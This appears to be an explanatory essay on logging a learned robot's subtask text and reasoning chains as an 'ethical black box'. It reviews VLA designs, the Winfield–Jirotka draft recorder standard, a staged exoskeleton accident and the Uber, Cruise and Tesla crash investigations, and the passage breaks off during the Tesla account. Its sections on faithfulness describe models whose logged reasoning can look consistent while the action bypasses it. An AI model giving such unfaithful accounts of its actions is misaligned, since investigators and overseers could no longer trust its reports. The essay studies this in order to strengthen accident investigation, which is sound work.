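# Recording a Robot's Subtask Text and Reasoning as an Ethical Black Box for Incident Investigation

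## What text does a learned robot produce before it acts, and why record it?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot movements. Some robots that use VLAs also generate text before they move. The text may be a short command such as "pick up the mug", or a longer passage that describes the scene, sets out a plan and names the next step. Anyone can read this text and it takes little storage, so it is an obvious thing to record in case the robot hurts somebody. In 2017, before VLAs existed, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry a recorder for that purpose, an "ethical black box" modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. How much a VLA's text would add to such a recorder depends on how the model produces the text and how the text is connected to the robot's movements.

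### From images to movement

To build a vision-language-action model, engineers take a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on web data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the name to RT-2, a system that expressed robot actions in the same tokens that a language model uses for words. Most of the robot training is imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and the network learns to use the images and the instruction to predict each action the person chose.

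Because of its size, a VLA may run only a few times a second, while an arm needs new targets tens of times a second. Most recent VLAs that handle objects therefore output an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands produced in one pass. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues) describes a household robot whose model issues target positions 50 times a second. Simple feedback controllers track those targets, with no separate trajectory planner or collision check between the network and the motors, so unless the hardware fails, the network and its inputs explain the robot's movements.

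Many VLAs generate no text. RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA go straight from images and an instruction to action. In another common design, which Kadam and Parsa call dual-system, a slow VLM passes numerical features that people can't read as sentences to a fast action module. A recorder on such a robot could save the images and motor commands, but it would have no generated text to save.

### Where the text arises

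Current designs produce text in two places. One is between the two levels of a hierarchical VLA, a robot system in which a high-level model writes subtasks in words and a low-level policy (the usual robotics term for whatever maps inputs to actions) turns each into movement. These short instructions are the subtask text.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a high-level model writes text commands for a low-level policy. When a user asks for a vegetarian sandwich, the high-level model receives the request and the camera images and writes "pick up one piece of lettuce". The low-level policy receives that command, the camera images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs an action chunk. The high-level model runs again after one second, or immediately if the user interrupts, so ten minutes of work would produce about 600 lines of subtask text, many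 of them repeats. The high-level model can also add a spoken reply, which the software plays through a speaker and deletes from the command before the low-level policy receives it. A recorder that kept only the robot's speech would therefore miss the commands sent to the low-level policy.

Black and colleagues put both levels into a single network. Their π0.5 model first generates a subtask and then, with the subtask as input, an action chunk. In a home that was not in its training data, a person asked it to place the dishes in the sink, and the subtask text included "pick up plate", "put plate in the sink" and "pick up the spoon". The model uses images from all four of the robot's cameras to generate the subtask, but not the rear camera's images to compute the movement.

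The timing of new instructions varies more than these two examples suggest. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the hierarchical systems in the literature as a single loop. The high-level model writes an instruction, and the low-level policy acts on it repeatedly, using fresh images, until some rule returns control to the high-level model, such as a timer or a detector that checks whether the subtask is complete. The paper recommends a timer of four to eight seconds. During that interval, the text in the log stays the same, even if a child reaches across the table.

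A single model can also generate the text itself, as a reasoning chain before each action or before some of them. A reasoning chain is longer than a subtask and describes the scene, the plan and the next step. In embodied chain-of-thought, engineers train a VLA to write out plans, subtasks, motions and the positions of objects and the gripper before it outputs an action. Kadam and Parsa report that this raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points without any additional robot data. Developers therefore have a reason to generate such text even if they never use it to investigate accidents.

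*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, gives samples of the text a humanoid robot produces as it packs objects into a white bag. One entry gives the next step as "pick up the yellow tennis ball from the table with your left hand" and describes the motion as "left arm moves forward". Later a water bottle slips out of the right hand and lands near the left one, and the next entry has the left hand pick it up. An investigator with only the joint data would have to work out from the geometry why the robot changed hands.

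The same report combines the two designs. A separate planning model sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA breaks this into subtasks of a few seconds each ("pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe") and sometimes further into single motions ("move the gripper to the left"). One robot can therefore produce text at three levels of detail, and a log entry means little unless it shows which level it came from. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that reasoning inside one policy does not necessarily create an interface between two levels. An engineer can record the commands that two separate models exchange, but with a single model the recorder has to extract the text from the model's own output.

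Both companies still build robots this way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planning model that works out the steps of a task and a VLA that carries them out. Physical Intelligence, the company behind Hi Robot and π0.5, has shown its 2026 model π0.7 operating an air fryer under a high-level policy that generates subtasks in words. In that setup, the action model also receives a computer-generated image of the goal for each subtask, which a text-only log would omit.

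### The path around the text

A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let *o* be the observation, meaning everything the model receives at a given moment: camera images, joint positions and the user's instruction. Let *z* be the text and *a* the action, usually an action chunk. The policy, π, assigns probabilities to outputs. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write a policy that reasons in text as

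π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) · π(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the model produces this text and this action together, given the observation. It equals the probability of the text given the observation, π(*z* | *o*), times the probability of the action given both the text and the observation, π(*a* | *z*, *o*).

This equation is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any model that writes text before it acts. It does not guarantee that the text affects the action. The observation *o* appears again in π(*a* | *z*, *o*), so the action step can use the image as well as the text. Training could therefore produce a network in which π(*a* | *z*, *o*) is the same for every *z*. That robot would move the same way after writing "pick up the mug" as it would after writing "pick up the plate" or writing nothing.

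Engineers cannot simply cut the direct path, because an arm that received only the words "pick up the mug" would not have the mug's position. Foutter and colleagues describe a strict ideal in which each piece of text depends only on the piece before it and the action depends only on the last piece. They call this assumption a strong one, even though they work on cars, where the last piece is a manoeuvre such as "turn right". A gripper would need at least coordinates in the text, updated whenever something moved.

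Designs differ in how much of *o* can reach the action without passing through the text. In Hi Robot and π0.5, the subtask replaces the user's request as input to the low level, so the request can reach the arm only through the subtask text, though images and joint positions still arrive directly. The Gemini Robotics 1.5 model appends its reasoning to a context that already contains the request, so the request can also reach the action directly.

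Training does little to stop the low-level policy from ignoring the text. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy can usually draw on the images and the instruction as well as the plan, and that the training objective does not force it to use the plan. The paper studied plans made of numerical target positions, but the same argument applies to text. Suppose that in every demonstration with a single mug on an empty table, the person picked up the mug. The network can then predict the action from the picture alone, and it loses no accuracy by ignoring the text. Training pushes the network to use the text only if the demonstrations pair the same picture with different subtasks and different movements.

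When a robot's logged text matches its action, that proves little about whether the text influenced the action, because the same image feeds both. With a mug in view, the model will probably write "pick up the mug" and the arm will probably go to the mug, whether or not the text had any influence on the arm. Foutter and colleagues make the same point about reasoning chains, noting that a policy can generate text that is consistent at every step and still compute its action by a pathway that bypasses the text. Such text lacks faithfulness, which means reflecting the process that produced the action, so that changing the text would change the action accordingly. A log alone cannot establish faithfulness, because it records only the text the model generated, not what the model would have done with different text.

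### What a cockpit recording adds to flight data

Large airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a guide from the American accident investigation board, the data recorder on a newly built aircraft must log at least 88 measurements, including time, altitude, airspeed and heading, and some recorders track over a thousand more. The voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation and radio calls, along with engine noise, warnings and the click of switches. Investigators need both because altitude and airspeed data can show that an aircraft descended but not whether the crew meant it to. According to the ATSB's *Black box flight recorders*, a fact sheet from the Australian investigators, flight data often show what happened, and the voice recording often gives insight into why. The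 fact sheet adds that around 80 per cent of aircraft accidents involve human factors. The flight data recorder also notes each time the crew transmitted by radio, so that investigators can line up the two records.

A robot already has the equivalent of flight data in its joint angles, motor commands and gripper forces. It also has video from the cameras it uses as input, whereas the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* shows that American investigators are still asking for video in the cockpit. Only a counterpart to cockpit voice recordings is missing, and readable text looks like one.

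Suppose a household robot is clearing the breakfast table, and its owner has asked it to take the plates. The arm swings low, the gripper strikes a full mug, and hot coffee scalds the owner's hand. The movement data give the arm's path, its speed and the instant of contact. They fit a robot that was reaching for the mug against the owner's request equally as well as one that was reaching for a plate behind it and came in too low. One line of subtask text from the second before the collision seems to show which happened. If it reads "pick up the mug", the investigator will look at the high-level model, which chose the wrong object; if it reads "pick up the plate", the investigator will look at the low-level policy and its aim. Without that line, the investigator would have to search for an explanation in the network's billions of numbers.

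Developers already present this text as a way to understand the robot. Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) notes that people can inspect Hi Robot's commands because they are in natural language. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Gemini Robotics 1.5 can explain its thinking in words, "making its decisions more transparent". The technical report adds that visible reasoning lets people predict the robot's next steps and makes its operation safer, though it describes its evidence for this as qualitative. Text only has to match the robot's movements to help a bystander predict them, but an investigator needs to know what produced them.

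Subtask text may be better evidence than a cockpit recording in one respect, because a subtask is an input to the component that moves the arm, while pilots' talk only accompanies what they do. But the text helps explain why something happened only if it influenced the robot's movement. Investigators have long experience of how pilots' words relate to their actions, and they can question a crew that survives. In a VLA, the relation between text and action depends on training and may differ from one version of the model to the next.

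In the breakfast accident, the log might contain the line "pick up the plate" even though the robot reached for the mug. Or the line might read "pick up the mug" and match the movement because both came from the same image. If the text and the movement can differ, what does the log prove?

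## What is the ethical black box?

The ethical black box (EBB) is a recorder that stores a robot's sensor readings, movements and decisions, each with the date and time, so that investigators can read them after an accident. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed it in *The case for an ethical black box*. They and various colleagues later drafted a standard format for the recorder, built several versions and staged accidents for volunteers to investigate. The robots in this work were much simpler than VLA-controlled robots, but the format has a field for the reason behind a decision, and much of a learned robot's text would probably go there.

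### The argument of 2017

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argue that robots will have accidents, and will have more of them as they leave the factory. Industrial robots usually work inside safety cages, and their operators take training courses. A care robot or robot toy works beside old people and children who have had little more preparation than they would need to use a vacuum cleaner. Accident figures are hard to find. The paper cites 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015, but Winfield and colleagues knew of a security robot that bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because the national press reported it.

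To find out why a robot hurt someone, an investigator needs to know what the robot sensed and what its software was doing just before. If the robot has no recorder, the investigator has to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill for that information. Winfield (2017), in a blog post also titled *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, argues that nobody will be able to investigate robot accidents properly without an ethical black box.

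Because the recorder helps to show how and why a robot caused an accident, Winfield and Jirotka call it "an essential part of establishing accountability and responsibility". They also argue that robots without this transparency are unlikely to win the public's trust. A year later, in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018), they set out the broader principle that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision.

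Aviation only partly supports the accountability claim. Air accident investigators work to prevent future accidents, and Winfield and colleagues point out that nobody may use the information from a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Similar rules inside airlines and hospitals encourage staff to speak openly. If a recorder were also used to assign blame, manufacturers and operators would have a reason to record as little as they can.

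There is little evidence on whether fitting robots with an ethical black box would change how much the public trusts them. *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* reports that fire and rescue staff wanted swarms of robots to store all their data with timestamps, in case of an investigation. So some likely users would ask for a recorder, but this does not show how it would affect public trust.

The word "ethical" refers to the duty to fit the recorder, not to its contents. Winfield and colleagues explained the name in a 2020 footnote: "Because it would be unethical not to have one."

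*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discusses robots with an ethical governor, a component that checks possible actions against ethical rules before the robot acts. The paper proposes that the black box store the governor's internal states in the moments before an accident, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". It also suggests a "Why did you do that?" button for care robots and, for governors that simulate the consequences of each action, a playback tool that would show an investigator which alternatives the robot had.

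"Exactly" is defensible for a governor built from explicit rules, because the stored states are the steps of the computation that chose the action. But *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* concludes that a readable explanation of a neural network's decision must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie", because the network may use a million features and the explanation can name only a few. A VLA's reasoning chain is readable text from such a network. An investigator who trusted it as much as a rule-based governor's stored states would trust it far more than the paper justifies.

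### What the 2022 draft specifies

In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft, version 0.1, of an open standard, which anyone can read and implement for free. They asked for comments on it. The draft describes a software module that runs alongside the robot's control program or on another computer connected to the robot. It does not cover hardware, although the 2020 paper had described a rugged unit that could survive an accident.

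The module writes its records as text. A single meta data record (MD) identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and the person responsible for the robot, with contact details. A single "data data" record (DD) serves as an index, giving the number of records stored, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and where the next one will go. The remaining robot data records (RD) hold the robot's operational data.

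The storage holds a fixed number of robot data records. Once it is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. The index record in the draft's example lists 400 records, which would cover about 11 minutes at the default timings. If a robot kept running after an accident, the recorder could soon overwrite the evidence. For comparison, the 2020 paper gives 17 to 25 hours for a flight data recorder and as little as 30 seconds for the recorder in a car.

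Data flow only from the robot to the recorder. Winfield and colleagues call the recorder passive because it accepts data from the robot's controller without affecting the robot's operation. A fault in the recorder should therefore not cause an accident, and an investigator need not ask whether the recording changed the robot's behaviour.

By default, the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a camera image every 10 seconds, or less often if the robot moves slowly. It saves irregular events, such as a user's command, when they occur. These intervals suit a small wheeled robot, but the arm that π0.5 controls receives 100 target positions in 2 seconds and could hit a mug and draw back between two entries.

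Within a record, each field starts with a four-character label. The draft's example of a robot data record comes from a wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. In shortened form it looks like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time, to the millisecond |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
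| irSe | 005:0.05 | Reading from infrared sensor 5 |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | Reading from infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe | 007:0.15 | Reading from infrared sensor 7 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Decision code, then the reason |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

An investigator can check the record's stated reason against its sensor readings. The reason is an obstacle, and the readings from sensors 6 and 7 differ from those of the other six, which are all 0.05. The decision is harder to interpret because the record gives only the code 0020. According to a comment beside the example, the robot was turning left to avoid something on its right, but the comment is not part of the record. The draft lets the manufacturer or operator define the codes, so an investigator would need their list.

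The checksum is a short number computed from the rest of the record. If a storage fault changes a character, recomputing the checksum will almost certainly give a different number and reveal the damage. The draft calls for a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash function, still to be chosen, but gives the field eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits. Neither length would detect tampering, because someone who edits a record can compute a matching checksum for the new version. The draft defines the EBB as a system for "securely recording" data, but specifies nothing that would prevent or reveal a deliberate change.

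The draft also requires very little content. It lists 18 fields specific to robot data, but 16 are optional, including every field for sensors, motors, images, text and decisions. A recorder would comply even if its records contained only a size, date, time and checksum. Some freedom makes sense because a robot without touch sensors has no touch readings to save, but the draft could have required each robot to record data from the sensors and motors it has.

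The examples also contain mistakes. The example above omits the robot's own clock time, one of the two robot data fields that the draft requires. In a longer sample log, a command to run has a timestamp about ten seconds earlier than the entries on either side of it. This hardly matters in a first draft, but in a real log the same error could make a command appear to come before the movement that prompted it.

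### Where a learned robot's text would go

Of the three fields in the draft that hold words, txtC stores commands that a user types or speaks, and txtR stores the robot's replies, whether shown on a screen or played through a speaker. In the breakfast accident, the owner's request to take the plates would go into txtC and any spoken answer into txtR. The line "pick up the plate" fits neither field, because it passes from one part of the robot to another.

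The closest match is decC, which holds the robot's decision about its next action. It consists of a four-character code followed by an optional text string for the reason. Subtask text fits this format awkwardly because the manufacturer has to number the robot's possible decisions in advance, up to 9,999 of them, whereas a high-level model can write any sentence. The manufacturer could assign one code to mean "new subtask" and put the words in the string, but the log would then present the instruction as the reason for following it. A reasoning chain suits the string better because it often gives reasons. Manufacturers can also define their own fields, labelled sysX, but they then lose the common format that a standard is meant to provide.

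A more serious difficulty is that the reason a VLA logs may not be what caused its movement. If a programmer writes a wheeled robot's rule for avoiding obstacles, the same branch of the program can turn the wheels and write "obstacle detected" to the log. Barring a bug, that reason is correct because the program reaches that line only when it detects an obstacle. A VLA's reason would come from the network's text output, and the network could have produced the same movement without using that text. The draft has no field for how the robot produced its reason, so the two strings would look alike in the log, and an investigator used to the wheeled robot might give the VLA's string the same weight.

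Another benefit of a standard recorder, according to Winfield and colleagues, is that it could help a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" They note that the robot's control system would have to read its own recorder to answer, which would break the rule that data flow one way. The draft does not resolve this conflict. A separate program could read a copy of the log and answer the user without sending anything back to the controller. Its answer would be a new text written after the event, so an investigator should keep it apart from the original entries.

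### Recorders built and an accident staged

Most of the practical work took place in RoboTIPS, a five-year project with British public research funding. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) reports that Winfield had started work on a software module for the recorder. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that, by the time the draft standard appeared, the project had built and tested several model recorders, including ones for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and MIRO, an animal-shaped robot.

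The project also planned mock accidents, because a recorder can work perfectly and still be useless to an investigator. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol in which an actor plays a woman who has fallen at home near a care robot. Volunteers who do not know about the accident in advance play the neighbour and the paramedic. Outside investigators then have a day to work out what happened from the log and the written testimony. The planned log included voice recordings of people talking to the robot, because the team expected these conversations to be crucial.

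Part of the work moved online because of the pandemic. In November 2020, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, 2021) held 22 video interviews, recording about 12 hours in total. Each participant imagined finding a neighbour on the floor, decided what to do, and afterwards told the manager of the housing complex what they had seen. The interviews showed that the method could draw out detailed testimony, but they tested witnesses' accounts without a log to compare them with.

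*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident that the project staged in February 2024 with a real powered exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps a person lift loads. In the scenario, a warehouse worker called Paul argues with his co-worker Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike claims that Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him. Paul goes back to lifting boxes alone, against his manager's advice, and a colleague later finds him unconscious on the floor.

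The recorder saved 12 values every second, covering readings from muscle sensors on the upper arms, the decision signals that activate the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a minor fault kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log. Two volunteer investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log.

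The investigators tentatively concluded that Paul had not pushed Mike, because the log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time of the scuffle. They had low confidence in this because, without the muscle data, they could not tell whether Paul had tried to move the arms. Subtask text might fill a similar gap in a learned robot's log.

The investigators had high confidence about Paul's accident. Every value in the log had dropped to zero when he fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The project team had in fact disconnected it as part of the scenario. However, the debriefing revealed that a row of zeros could mean either a failed robot or a failed recorder, so the zeros were not the "clear and unambiguous evidence" that Winfield and colleagues call them. The paper therefore recommends a heartbeat, a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and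 is working. Testimony also supported the investigators' conclusion. Paul recalled that the device had stopped responding, and in the scenario the paramedic could not move Paul's arm because the exoskeleton had stiffened.

The investigators learned from the interviews alone that Paul had ignored his manager and broken a safety rule by working unsupervised. So the 2017 claim that proper investigation is impossible without a recorder is too strong, at least for the human causes of an accident. The investigators had trouble reading the log data and asked for a tool to plot or replay it. They also wished they had looked at the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. But they worried that reading it first could mislead them, since a log can be persuasive even when it shows only part of what happened.

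The trial is limited evidence for the recorder. It involved only one staged event and two investigators. Nobody investigated the same event without the log, so the trial doesn't show how much the log improved the findings. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, co-wrote both the 2020 paper on accident investigation and the protocol, which ruled out project researchers as investigators. The power cut was also an easy fault for a recorder to reveal. If a VLA reached for the wrong object, the robot would still have full power, and no value in its log would drop to zero.

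### Who has taken it up

The idea reached a standards body before the draft format existed. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The standard grades an autonomous system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

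For accident investigators, a robot reaches level 1 if a device can record and play back the situation around it. Level 2 requires a log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times. At level 3, the log must also include high-level decisions and follow an existing standard. No such standard existed for robots in general in 2021, and the EBB draft could help fill that gap. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

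To credit a VLA with level 4 for saving its reasoning chains, an assessor would need evidence that the chains were faithful, as well as the log itself. P7001 defines transparency as information that is honest and relevant to the causes of an action, and the paper takes "honest" to rule out anything false or deceptive. A reasoning chain that had no influence on the robot's movement is not relevant to its causes.

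Winfield and colleagues also choose level 3 for a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner. They consider the higher levels unnecessary because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a VLA in a home should meet level 4 or 5, although compliance requires only level 1 for any one of the five audiences. The paper also cites research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, a risk for investigators as much as for users.

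The IEEE published the finished standard as 7001-2021. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment that applied its provisions for users and bystanders, which cover what a robot tells the people around it, not what it records. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) presents the recorder as a design pattern for all kinds of AI systems, with automated driving as an example. According to the catalogue, designers must first identify the ethical metrics to collect. Winfield and colleagues did not use the name to mean a recorder of ethical metrics, and their draft has no field for them.

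*The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, a notice from Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute, reports that the project also brought the standard to a meeting with a parliamentary group in Britain. These efforts show interest from researchers and policymakers, but they do not show that any manufacturer sells robots with the recorder inside. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues said they intended to publish further drafts, but their exoskeleton paper still cited the first draft two years later. That paper describes a recorder that wrote its values to a plain CSV file, but does not specify whether the file followed the draft's format.

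### How far the aviation analogy holds

Winfield and Jirotka compared their recorder to the flight data recorder, and the comparison works for most of the draft's fields. Subtask text is closer to the conversation captured by a cockpit voice recorder. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues described the EBB with both aircraft recorders in mind. They wanted it to let a robot give an account of its own actions in plain language, but warned against taking this account at face value. In their view, the box makes robots safer only as part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts.

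The comparison with cockpit talk is weakest when it comes to the speaker. A pilot who reports an engine failure is separate from the engine, so the pilot's mistakes and the engine's faults have different causes. A VLA's text comes from the system under investigation, and one fault can affect both the text and the movement. Suppose the breakfast robot's network mistakes the mug for a plate. The log records "pick up the plate", and the arm goes straight to the mug. An investigator would see a sensible instruction followed by a bad movement and would probably blame the low-level policy's aim, when both levels had made the same recognition error.

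Investigators can also check cockpit talk against the other sounds on the same recording. Recorded text comes entirely from the model, so they have to check it against other fields, as with the wheeled robot, whose infrared readings supported the reason in the log. For "pick up the plate", the best check would be a camera image from the same moment, but the draft's default is one image every ten seconds, and a system like Hi Robot may issue ten commands in that time.

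The analogy also depends on institutions like those that make flight recorders useful. Britain founded the first national air accident agency in 1915, and international conventions now govern how such agencies work. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent for robots in homes and care homes, and they doubted that England's care and workplace regulators had the expertise to investigate. They expected an investigation team to need one of the manufacturer's senior engineers, partly to supply and interpret the log, which means the team would rely on the company whose product is under suspicion to explain the evidence.

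Even a sincere statement of intent may not explain an action. Webb and colleagues draw on the work of Lucy Suchman, who argued that people produce plans when they reason about action, but that plans are not the mechanism that generates the action. They use this argument against relying too much on ethical guidelines, but it applies equally well to text in a log. Subtask text may be an exception, since the low-level policy receives it as an input. Unlike an air accident investigator studying a pilot's words, an engineer can test this by changing the subtask text and seeing whether the arm moves differently.

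## What have logs settled in past incidents with automated systems?

Neither the volunteers who investigated the staged exoskeleton accident nor the team that gave them the log had anything at stake. After a real crash, the company that holds the log may face prosecution or a large damages claim. Three crashes involving automated cars show how well logs have worked under that pressure. Two of the cars recorded short judgements, such as "bicycle" or "side impact", which resemble very brief subtask text, though none of the three wrote sentences.

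### Tempe: labels that decided the braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control of the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the system's own data:

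| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
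| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman in time to stop but never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would be in front of the car.

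At that point the system planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer had room. Two further design choices then took effect. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard, without alerting the operator, to guard against false alarms. The system was also programmed not to brake hard just to soften a collision that the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

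No witness could have reported any of this. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact, and her tablet displayed the route, not the labels. A recorder that stored only fault codes would not have captured it either, because the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The video alone was misleading, because the woman appears in it only two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at night could see much further than the footage suggests.

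The labels were good evidence because Uber's engineers had made the braking decision depend on them. One part of the software labelled each object, the next used the label to predict a path, and the next planned the car's motion around that path. The log shows this dependence, with the predicted path going back to "standing still" at almost every change of label. The NTSB could follow a known rule from each label to its consequence, but no such rule connects a VLA's text to its movements.

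After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In a simulation of the crash, a later version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

The log reveals less about why the system chose those labels, because a label can show what the next component received without showing how the network arrived at it. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk. In another, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not predict one crossing there, and that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

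Uber supplied the data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators checked the car's recorded motion against data that Volvo's own modules had independently saved from the seconds around the impact. They had no second source for the labels, because Uber's system switched off Volvo's pedestrian detection whenever it was driving.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction for the previous 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. Uber's cameras had also been filming operators before the crash. The video could have revealed that operators were using their phones, but supervisors said they rarely looked at it.

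### Cruise: a wrong entry and an incomplete account

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. In a filing to a Californian regulator, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent examined the taxi's behaviour, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials.

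Exponent traced the dragging to a mistake about the direction of the impact. When the car detected a collision, its software checked where it had last tracked nearby objects. The car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classed a frontal impact as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car tried to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not recognize this. The car stopped when one wheel's motion no longer matched the others', which the software treated as a malfunction.

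Like the car in Tempe, the Cruise car failed to classify the pedestrian consistently, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's software responded to any object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so the label made no difference. Investigators had to know how each system used its labels to tell that inconsistent classification was a cause in Tempe but not in the dragging.

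The car wrongly classified the collision as a "side impact" and acted on that classification, so a record of the error was more useful to Exponent than a correct description of the collision would have been. However, Exponent relied on Cruise for the data and for explanations of the software, and the public version of its report redacts much of the detailed analysis.

By 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer had worked out from the car's data that it had moved forward with the woman underneath. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators that day. Yet Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", and showed them a shorter video that ended at the impact.

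Cruise planned to show regulators the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise sent the video the same day to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, with a written report that left out the dragging. Cruise's next report, ten days after the crash, also omitted it. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that the 30-day report did mention the dragging.

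California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, saying the company had shown it only part of the video at a meeting. Cruise staff said they had played all of it. Although the crash was well recorded, nobody had recorded the meeting, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw.

The recordings also could not settle whether Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish such intent. Smith points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. Later that year, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

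### Tesla: the missing snapshot

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disputed whether the data still existed. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked Chevrolet in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides. Electrek (2025), in an account sharply critical of Tesla, reports from the trial transcript that the car bundled its video and sensor data into one file within about three minutes, sent this "collision snapshot" to Tesla's server, and deleted its own copy. According to The Spokesman-Review, the snapshot showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including Benavides.

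Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find the crash data. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to greentheonly, a hacker who had a following for recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to The Washington Post's account, quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), the hacker searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and within minutes found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

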